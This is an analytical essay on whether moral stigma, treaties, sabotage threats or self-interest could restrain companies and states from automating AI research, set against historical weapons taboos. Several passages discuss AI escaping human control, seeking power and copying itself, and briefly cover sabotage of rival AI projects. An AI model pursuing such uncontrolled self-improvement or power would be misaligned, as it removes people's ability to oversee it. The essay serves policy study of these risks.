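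The letter warned of danger but accused nobody. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This may well be true, but it also gives every company the same excuse. If competition is to blame, an engineer can sign the letter and keep automating research without feeling like a hypocrite. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That could make an agreement easier to reach, but it would not make automating AI research disgraceful.

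The pressure grew in September. On the 7th, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He asked the countries where companies develop AI to agree on red lines. The next day, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on the 12th, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

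Türk welcomed the essay two days later but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). He addressed his letter to governments and AI developers (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) says that he also urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. This was probably the most authoritative condemnation so far to name the practice, although a UN human rights chief cannot give orders to states or companies.

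National leaders were more careful, and their statement does not mention self-improvement. The President of Finland published it on 21 September with 22 names, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. The leaders noted warnings that development could outpace their ability to manage the risks. They also suggested an international institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". That wording could cover a threshold for automated research, but also one for designing biological weapons or hacking. Leaving out self-improvement may have made the statement easier to sign, since a government could support human control without deciding how much automation was too much.

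Three days later, civil society groups called for a limit on AI self-improvement, which the leaders had left out. It is the first request in AI Safety Connect's statement, which 22 organisations had backed by 28 September. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, called the leaders' proposals "excellent first steps". He wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and he warned them not to shield AI companies from liability.

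The Paris Call followed in November. It was the only one of these documents that both governments and leading AI companies formally accepted, but it covers only testing.

The campaign began to target Anthropic as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement that condemned Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance" and its political influence. Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates, and co-founders of the AI companies xAI and Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies and told investors to think about the lives of their loved ones. This was stigma in the full sense because it condemned the developer as well as the practice. But some signatories had founded companies in the same industry,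 and complaints about political influence have little to do with self-improvement, so Anthropic's defenders could attribute some of the condemnation to rivalry.

On 19 November around a hundred people stood in the rain outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, according to an AFP report that Ban RSI quotes. Coxon spoke to them. One sign read "Don't invest in extinction", and others expanded RSI as "Really Stupid Idea". KQED, a local broadcaster, reported four arrests. The listing went ahead the same day. Ban RSI has called its next rally for 7 December at the California State Capitol in Sacramento, so it is now targeting lawmakers as well as investors.

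### What the companies are doing

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has produced the best outside evidence of how far automation has gone. Anthropic commissioned it to study the company's research and gave it internal data. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, though "with substantial uncertainty". If that is right, the models' improvement would have sped up by only about a fifth without that help.

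In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The Future of Life Institute cites a figure of over 90 per cent from the documents for Anthropic's share sale. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. This is a better measure of how close Anthropic is to what campaigners fear than the share of code, because Claude evidently wrote a great deal of code for projects that people were still leading.

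Anthropic's safety policy, which the company writes and can revise itself, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The company told prospective investors in the autumn that it might reach this threshold "imminently". On 10 November it said it had reached it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. It did not announce that it would stop. The Future of Life Institute points out that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had abandoned promises to pause unsafe development and removed some of its tripwires for self-improvement.

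In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had its "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks. According to *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments that people asked for.

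Google DeepMind's accounts are harder to reconcile. According to Decrypt, the laboratory reported in October that its progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet on 29 November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Progress may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been using the looser definition, under which any help from AI counts.

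### Hidden, excused or advertised?

Companies are open about pursuing self-improving AI but hide some of the details. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. A company protecting a valuable technique would do the same even if nobody disapproved of it. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This comes closer to concealment, but Anthropic had invited METR in and allowed it to publish the criticism. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an October report as a rare look at how companies are pursuing self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

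Anthropic boasts and warns in public, sometimes in the same document, though Tegmark accuses it of having "two faces", one that warns the public and another that boasts privately to investors. Apart from an investor presentation that leaked in 2023, his institute's evidence comes mostly from blog posts, interviews and share-sale documents that anyone can read. Anthropic calls its use of Claude a competitive advantage, and tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that these risks will grow as AI takes over more of the research. Securities law partly explains this candour, because a company can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk from the people buying its shares.

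The companies' excuses do follow the norm to some extent. None of the leading American developers says publicly that people should have no control over AI research. Their leaders say that people still supervise the work, that competition prevents them from slowing down alone, and that governments should help them all slow down together. This resembles Austria's response to stigma, which was to accept the standard and deny deserving the label. But Austria's leaders did not advertise the conduct they were defending, whereas OpenAI set a public target for automating research and Anthropic urged its competitors to publish figures like its own. Both companies evidently expected the numbers to earn them more admiration than disgrace.

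Some employees seem to feel disgrace, or at least fear. Coxon quit his job. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, stayed but wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who believes that and still works on AI must think that leaving would make things worse, or that a careful company is the best place to reduce the danger. Many employees probably share this view, which protects them from the campaign's accusation because they can see their work as preventing the harm.

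### Washington and Beijing

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on self-improving AI. The Trump administration's objections extend beyond self-improvement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later Trump dismissed every guardrail except a smart president, and David Sacks called Amodei's plan a way for large companies to keep out small ones. Sacks's charge has some force, since the heads of the biggest companies have publicly supported pacing. If accepted, it would also shift the stigma from those who race to those who ask for rules.

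China's government speaks more readily about losing control of AI. In 2024 its standards authorities published a framework that lists the risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested leading models for "uncontrolled" AI research and found that none had reached even its lower warning level. At the 2024 Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That was more than two years ago, and the account comes from the scientists' side. Officials also give up little by welcoming a red line while their companies are too far behind to cross it.

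Chinese companies advertise self-improvement much as American ones do. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the industry's eventual goal and AI that improves itself as a stage on the way. In March 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax promoted M2.7 as its first model to take a deep part in its own evolution, and said the model could do 30 to 50 per cent of the work in one of the company's research processes. Several Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments, but these do not forbid automated research. The reports on the July letter name only American employers, so an engineer in Hangzhou or Beijing who wanted to support it would have had few colleagues to join.

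Trump and Xi Jinping have put the subject on the diplomatic agenda. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that their governments plan could help campaigners, because officials who meet regularly to discuss superintelligence will find it hard to avoid the question of how companies are trying to build it. But both governments also have a reason not to condemn self-improving AI. If either hopes to trade a limit on self-improvement for a similar limit on the other side, it will not want to give up its bargaining position by calling the practice shameful first.

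Ban RSI answers the objection about China by saying that somebody has to show moral leadership, since everyone loses if each country waits for the others. It also argues that racing ahead does not secure an American lead, because companies have no time to protect what they discover. As an example, it cites a small start-up that broke into Anthropic's internal messages in 12 hours. This is a good reason for an American company to slow down and improve its security, but not for a Chinese company to slow down too, particularly if it is stealing the research.

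### A vague idea or a sales pitch?

The mathematician I. J. Good described self-improving AI in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one and set off an "intelligence explosion". Critics of the campaign doubt that his description fits what companies are doing now.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. A company's AI agents are many copies of the same model working on different tasks, and each step they automate needs some signal to replace a person's judgement. In programming and mathematics, a computer can supply that signal by checking whether the code runs or the answer is right. Companies train models on such tasks, and METR's tests also drew on them. Improvement on these tasks does not prove that a model can decide which questions are worth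 asking. Salvaggio argues that if nothing new enters the loop, it may produce something like the howl of a microphone held too close to its own speaker.

He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers asked AI agents to investigate the questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but were poor at research. They did not use feedback well, and they kept going when an approach had clearly failed. This supports the distinction between writing code and leading research. But companies have released stronger models since then, and METR found that research was speeding up even while people still made many of the decisions, so AI can help answer questions faster without choosing them.

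Other critics suspect that Anthropic's June warning was a sales pitch. The company issued it days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and not long after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". He said a slowdown was impossible in any case because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all boarding a "hype train". Three months later Musk publicly supported Amodei's call to pace development, though doing so required nothing of him.

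Campaigners trying to stigmatize self-improving AI face a serious problem. A company gains prestige if investors believe that its models can build their successors, and a campaign that calls those models dangerously powerful may strengthen that belief. When protesters outside Anthropic's offices warned that the company might be about to transform the world, they were also giving investors the best argument for buying its stock. Landmine makers never had this advantage, because campaigners' accounts of how well the mines worked did not attract investors.

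Campaigners reply that a vague boundary is a reason to set a limit. Ban RSI concedes that AI already helps to build AI and calls it "a matter of degree". It proposes stopping at today's level because that is a simple point to agree on, though nothing special happens there. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, accepts that automation has grown gradually. He told Fortune that Anthropic's own charts showed research getting "closer and closer to fully autonomous", and called full autonomy probably the worst idea in human history.

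Campaigners could also make more use of the charge of hype. If stronger models will add little to AI research, as the critics expect, a company would lose little by promising not to use them for it, but no leading company has made that promise.

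## What the cases have in common and how AI self-improvement compares

Most of the holdouts that gave up a stigmatized practice had little to lose by doing so. The table lists the value of each practice and five other conditions that might explain why stigma restrained some actors and not others. The entries are judgements, and several summarize a mixed record in a few words.

| Case | Clear line | Visible violation | Low value or good substitute | Vivid victims | Holdout depends on accusers | Shame or prestige | Result |
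|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Yes | Usually | For the US, not for armies facing a neighbour | Yes | A little | Shame | US largely stopped; Russia, India and Pakistan did not |
| Gas, US in 1945 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | A little | Shame | Not used |
| Gas, Syria | Yes | Yes, but disputed | No | Yes | A little | Shame | Gave up its declared stockpile under threat, kept attacking |
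| Nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Partly | Shame | None since 1945 |
| Nuclear testing | Yes | Except very small tests | For the US and Russia | Some | India did | Mixed | Very few since 1996 |
| Nuclear possession | Yes | Usually | No | Yes | A little | Prestige | None of the nine disarmed |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A little | Neither | Limits collapsed |
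| City bombing | No | Yes | No | Yes | A little | Neither | Limits collapsed |
| Whaling | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Animals | Only under US threats | Shame abroad, pride at home | Continued on a small scale |
| Cluster munitions, Textron | Yes | Yes | Small part of the business | Yes | Yes | Some shame | Production stopped |
| Gene-edited babies | Yes | Only if someone talks | Usually | Few | Yes | Mostly shame | One team known to have gone ahead |
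| Autonomous weapons | No | Rarely | No | Few | A little | Mixed | No clear restraint |
| Google's drone contract | Partly | To its staff | Small contract | Few | On its staff | Shame | Stopped, later dropped its pledge |
| AI self-improvement | No | Rarely | No | None yet | Companies partly, great powers little | Prestige | No leading developer has stopped |

### What separated success from failure

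How much holdouts valued the practice best distinguishes the cases where stigma restrained them from those where it didn't. Holdouts that refrained for decades could usually get what they wanted another way. The United States had conventional bombs, couples at risk of passing on a disease had embryo testing, and Textron had helicopters to sell. Stigma hardly slowed navies and air forces that believed they needed the forbidden method to win.

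Some cases break the pattern. Whaling was worth very little, but Norway, Iceland and Japan kept hunting, and in Japan foreign criticism helped to make whale meat a matter of national pride. Restraint has also held where the value was high. The head of the US Army wanted to use gas in 1945, but the US did not use it, and India has gone without nuclear tests that one of its own weapons scientists wanted. The American example covers about three months, but India's restraint has lasted 28 years. India also has more to lose than any other holdout from the country that would punish it. Accusers can apparently restrain a holdout from something it values highly if they control something it needs.

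A clear line seems necessary but far from sufficient. City bombing, whaling and autonomous weapons all had blurred boundaries, and none was restrained for long. Yet the submarine rule was the clearest of the limits between the wars, and it collapsed first. Vivid victims explain even less, since nearly every campaign had them, including the ones that failed. Visibility matters only if someone is willing to act on what they see, as the Syrian attacks showed.

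The fourteen cases in the table are too few to prove much, and they are not independent tests because the United States appears in most of them. Hindsight also distorts the column on value, because a weapon that armies have managed without for thirty years looks less useful now than it did to the officers who gave it up.

### Self-improvement against the same conditions

Even people who fear self-improving AI find it hard to say what they would forbid. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an October 2026 meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improving AI. One member thought no reasonable list was possible and left. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI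 would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

The members meant different things by AI self-improvement, as companies do, and they disagreed about what would follow from it. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that hacks systems and proves theorems. Others pictured AI that runs factories and builds robots, or AI whose reasoning people could not follow. Campaigners against landmines could show a child who had lost a leg, but opponents of self-improvement have no victim to show and don't agree on what the harm would look like.

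Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could in its computing environment. It built a small, poor one from a single prompt, then improved it when he asked. Such a request would not look unusual from outside the company. The plan for restraining AI in *The Closing Window* (2026) would let people keep using existing models freely while governments policed the training of new ones. But if catastrophically dangerous models appeared, inspectors would also have to detect forbidden work such as AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run such a dangerous model.

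AI self-improvement could be enormously valuable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher work around the clock. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper, co-written by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, calls this a "powerful lure" for states that want to overtake their rivals. The substitute is for people to keep doing AI research with today's models. This is slower, but that would matter a great deal only if a competitor didn't do the same.

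Companies depend on outsiders more than governments do, since they need staff, investors, customers and chips. The United States and China need much less from those likely to accuse them.

Finally, self-improvement still attracts admiration, unlike the injuries that weapons cause. One start-up pursuing it is called Recursive, and its website advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Another is called Ricursive Intelligence.

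### A rule for when an actor refrains

A simple inequality shows how these conditions fit together. An actor refrains when

*D + pS > B.*

*D* is the actor's own reluctance, which includes moral doubt and fear of an accident. *S* is what others would make the actor lose if they found out, and *p* is the chance that they find out. *B* is the advantage of going ahead. *D*, *S* and *B* are in the same units. The numbers below are invented.

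| | Marginal weapon | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, *B* | 10 | 100 |
| Own reluctance, *D* | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of exposure, *p* | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Losses imposed, *S* | 15 | 60 |
| *D + pS* | 15.5 | 29 |
| Decision | Refrain | Proceed |

Stigma changes the government's decision in the first example. Without it, the government would compare a reluctance of 2 with an advantage of 10 and use the weapon. In the second example, the losses are four times as large but still far too small to change the decision. For that, *S* would have to exceed (100 − 5) ÷ 0.4 = 237.5, almost four times its assumed value. Better inspection alone would not be enough, because even if exposure were certain, the left-hand side would rise only to 65, and *S* would still have to exceed 95.

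Rivals can change *B* more than accusers can change *S*. Suppose 75 of the 100 points in *B* come from the fear of falling behind. If every rival stopped and could prove it, *B* would fall to 25, and the same stigma would be enough. If rivals sped up and *B* rose to 150, *S* would have to exceed 362.5. But rivals' restraint can also raise *B* for an actor that wants to dominate rather than just keep up, because it gains most when everyone else has stopped.

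Unlike *S*, *D* does not depend on exposure, because a laboratory director who fears what a model might do will fear it just as much when the work is secret.

The rule treats a company or a government as a single person who calculates, although its members disagree and its leaders may ignore losses that come after they leave. It also does not fit a taboo, because it describes a calculation.

### Could a moral backlash starve the industry?

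Optimists think public disgust could slow AI more than any treaty. AI may first anger people in ordinary ways, by taking their jobs, producing sexual images of them or helping criminals. If enough of them came to see AI research as wicked, the stigma would spread to anyone involved in it. Talented graduates would choose other careers, investors would worry about their reputations, and suppliers would stop selling to AI companies. Colleagues and neighbours would report secret projects, and politicians would find it easier to pass laws. In terms of the rule, a backlash would raise *D*, *p* and *S* together.

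Stigma could hurt the AI industry at a few narrow points. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The chip supply depends on even fewer players. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Stigma would matter more if it reached a few firms like these than if it were spread thinly across the public.

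Many AI researchers already worry about automating their own work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that most participants saw serious risks in automating AI research. In 18 interviews, participants said automation would amplify other dangers, and in 17 they feared that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Because these doubts already exist, campaigners would only have to give people a reason to act on them.

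A general backlash against AI might not restrain self-improvement, however. People who have lost jobs to AI want them back, and parents angry about chatbots want their children protected. A company could meet both demands and keep automating its research, which customers never see. The people most disturbed by the work may also resign first, leaving it to colleagues who mind less, as could happen with embryologists.

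Stigma may also build too slowly to work. One participant in the interview study expected self-improvement to reduce the number of researchers companies need. If so, it would gradually remove the employees whose refusal could stop it. If a backlash against self-improvement took twenty years to build, as the one against whaling did, campaigners would have far fewer people inside the companies to persuade.

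### Prestige, secrecy and rivalry

The most serious objection comes from Dasdan (2025), who argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that leading in AI "confers prestige rather than stigma", so restraint looks like weakness. Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions, including military value, ease of verification and the availability of substitutes, and finds AI the hardest to restrain on all eight.

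Prestige makes *S* negative in the rule, because being found out brings admiration, investment and recruits. If *S* were −20 in the second example, the left-hand side would fall to −3, and raising the chance of exposure to 0.9 would lower it to −13. Publicity would then help the company, as it may have when protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices.

Dasdan offers little beyond assertion to support the claim about prestige, and his treatment of nuclear weapons suggests that prestige need not be permanent or complete. His table gives them a high reputational cost, while his text describes a mixture of stigma and prestige. Nuclear testing shows how the two can coexist. India and Pakistan celebrated their explosions in 1998 and have not tested since, yet both still take pride in their arsenals. Similarly, a country might be proud of having the best AI but ashamed of having let AI build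 it unsupervised. Campaigners would be asking it to give up a method but keep its rank, which is easier than giving up nuclear weapons, as opponents of possession ask. However, India already had a working bomb when it stopped testing, whereas an AI company that gave up automated research might lose its lead.

Secrecy is another difficulty, since a company can hide what its models do and a government can move the work onto classified networks. But a frontier project needs large data centres and many skilled people, some of whom talk. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a clinic, and even he had to deceive some of the staff. Leaks are more likely to reveal a large programme than a single experiment, but they may come after the programme has delivered its advantage.

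National rivalry could defeat stigma even if all AI development were visible to everyone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that uneven safety norms could push development towards countries with weaker oversight. It also draws on the idea that competition between states favours technologies that make states more competitive, regardless of their effect on human welfare. Stigma that took hold only in democracies would then put the developers most responsive to it at a disadvantage.

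Rivalry is partly a matter of belief, however. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, whereas American politicians and executives talk as if the race had begun. If they are right, part of *B* comes from fear that each side's rhetoric creates in the other. A campaign that made talk of a race embarrassing in Washington could reduce *B* even if it never embarrassed Beijing. But Chinese companies also advertise self-improvement, and Beijing could change its mind quickly.

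### Denying holdouts the means

Some proposals for reaching holdouts do not rely on shame. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would move every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored buildings. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. By one estimate cited in the draft, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after three years a developer would need a twenty-seventh as much.

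States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In a post on these holdouts, MIRI adds that members would ban imports of AI services from them and make it illegal for anyone under members' jurisdiction to fund, teach or otherwise help forbidden research there. A researcher who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computing centres for permitted uses. The chips that holdouts already had would slowly wear out or become obsolete.

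If a holdout still pursued superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions". According to MIRI's *Summary*, these start with trade restrictions and visa bans and could escalate to narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks. A state using force would have to explain its actions publicly, limit the damage and stop once the project stopped.

Such a coalition could probably restrain a small or poor holdout much better than stigma could, because it would make the practice difficult whatever the holdout thought of it. But the two holdouts that matter most, the United States and China, would have to lead the coalition. The draft says that the political will for this does not exist, and it offers no way to compel either country. Stigma might help create that will within the two countries, and it might make ordinary engineers and officials more willing to report cheating,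 but it would have to do so before the treaty existed, when stigma would be weakest.

Middle powers could try to start without the superpowers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that AI policy advisers at a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa discussed a coalition that Canada might lead. One adviser said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, alone called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Another participant had heard from people at American frontier companies who did not trust their own government and so wanted middle powers to act.

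One design for such a coalition would take effect once members accounted for a fifth of the world's economy and a fifth of its people. Members would then punish dangerous AI research with penalties that escalated from export controls to complete economic isolation. The Netherlands and South Korea could give such a group leverage, because the chip industry depends on their companies. Canada's landmine coalition had no comparable leverage and had to rely mostly on reputation. But many likely members depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington pressured its allies over the nuclear ban, which threatened its interests much less than a chip embargo would.

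### Threatening to wreck the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rival powers will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival getting close to dominance could corrupt its training data, disable its cooling systems or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

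Sabotage raises *S* without any moral judgement. An intelligence agency only has to convince its own government before attacking a company's computers, perhaps with evidence that it could never publish, whereas campaigners have to convince the public to disgrace the company. The relevant chance of exposure may therefore be much higher for sabotage than for a public campaign.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they are not sure cyberattacks alone would work. They think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. So the threat would be least credible early on, when the process would still be easy to stop.

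Stigma could make sabotage easier to justify. Disgust at chemical weapons helped to justify missile strikes on Syria that massacres with conventional weapons had not provoked. If governments came to regard self-improving AI as a crime against everyone, they could present an attack on a data centre as enforcement. That would strengthen deterrence, but it would also give a respectable excuse to a state that only wanted to cripple a competitor.

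### Stopping out of self-interest

A holdout might also stop out of fear. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would rush to build superintelligence if it understood that this would kill its own people too. The page compares such a government with North Korea, which ignored the rules against acquiring nuclear weapons but has not started a nuclear war. The page still calls for monitoring leaders who remain unconvinced, with military force as a last resort.

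Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a government would have to fear catastrophe before it chose to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. The choice depends on the gap between the two states' abilities, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and *C*, the harm from losing control. A safe victory is worth 1, so a *C* of 5 means that catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

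For two equally capable states, where the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, their formulas give these results:

- If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once *C* exceeds about 1.6.
- If the rival races, pausing is the better choice only once *C* exceeds about 8.9.

Below 1.6, both states race. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise races. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses out of caution while the other races to catch up.

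These figures estimate how much the rival's conduct matters, which the earlier invented examples only assumed. Here a rival that races makes restraint more than five times as hard to justify. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that it would win by racing. As AI improves and the path to superintelligence becomes clearer, the danger becomes easier to believe in, but the thresholds should also rise again, so governments may find a pause harder to accept.

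The model does not include shame, but a campaign could still matter by changing what leaders believe about *C* or by helping each side trust that the other is afraid. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments set up soon afterwards. Much of this evidence is old, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each state as a single rational actor and ignores elections. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

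Self-interest has restrained the strongest holdouts more reliably than stigma has. Fear of retaliation helped keep gas off European battlefields, and reciprocity explains much of the halt in nuclear testing. But those fears rested on things leaders had seen. A loss of control over AI is still only a prediction, and a leader who expects to win the AI race has an incentive to doubt it.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

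Writers on AI often draw on nuclear history when they discuss restraint. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do so and sorts them into studies of the early nuclear years, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these groups is about stigma itself, although some of the works discuss norms for cases where inspection would be difficult.

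Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is mostly software, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors can't count models as they count missiles. AI has also had no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, helps people avoid repeating failed plans, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy clearly would not work for AI is also useful.

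The taboo on using nuclear weapons is probably the worst guide to self-improving AI. A nuclear attack would be a single, unmistakable act, and a government can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them. Companies automate their research a little more every month, without anyone having to approve it in a single decision. The end of nuclear testing is a closer match, because it stopped a method of developing weapons but left existing weapons in place. However, seismic stations can detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions, and no comparable system can detect AI research.

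The closest match may be the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in the late 1930s, before the bomb existed, to persuade his colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. He feared where the work would lead, and he wanted scientists to hold back from promising research because of a harm that nobody had yet seen. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace which found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best, though he probably made other physicists more aware of what their work could do.

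Nuclear history also suggests who should do the condemning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and one study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could see a demand to freeze AI research at today's level in much the same way, since American companies are ahead. Its suspicion would be stronger if the demand came from those companies or their government, and somewhat weaker if it came from countries with no lead to protect.
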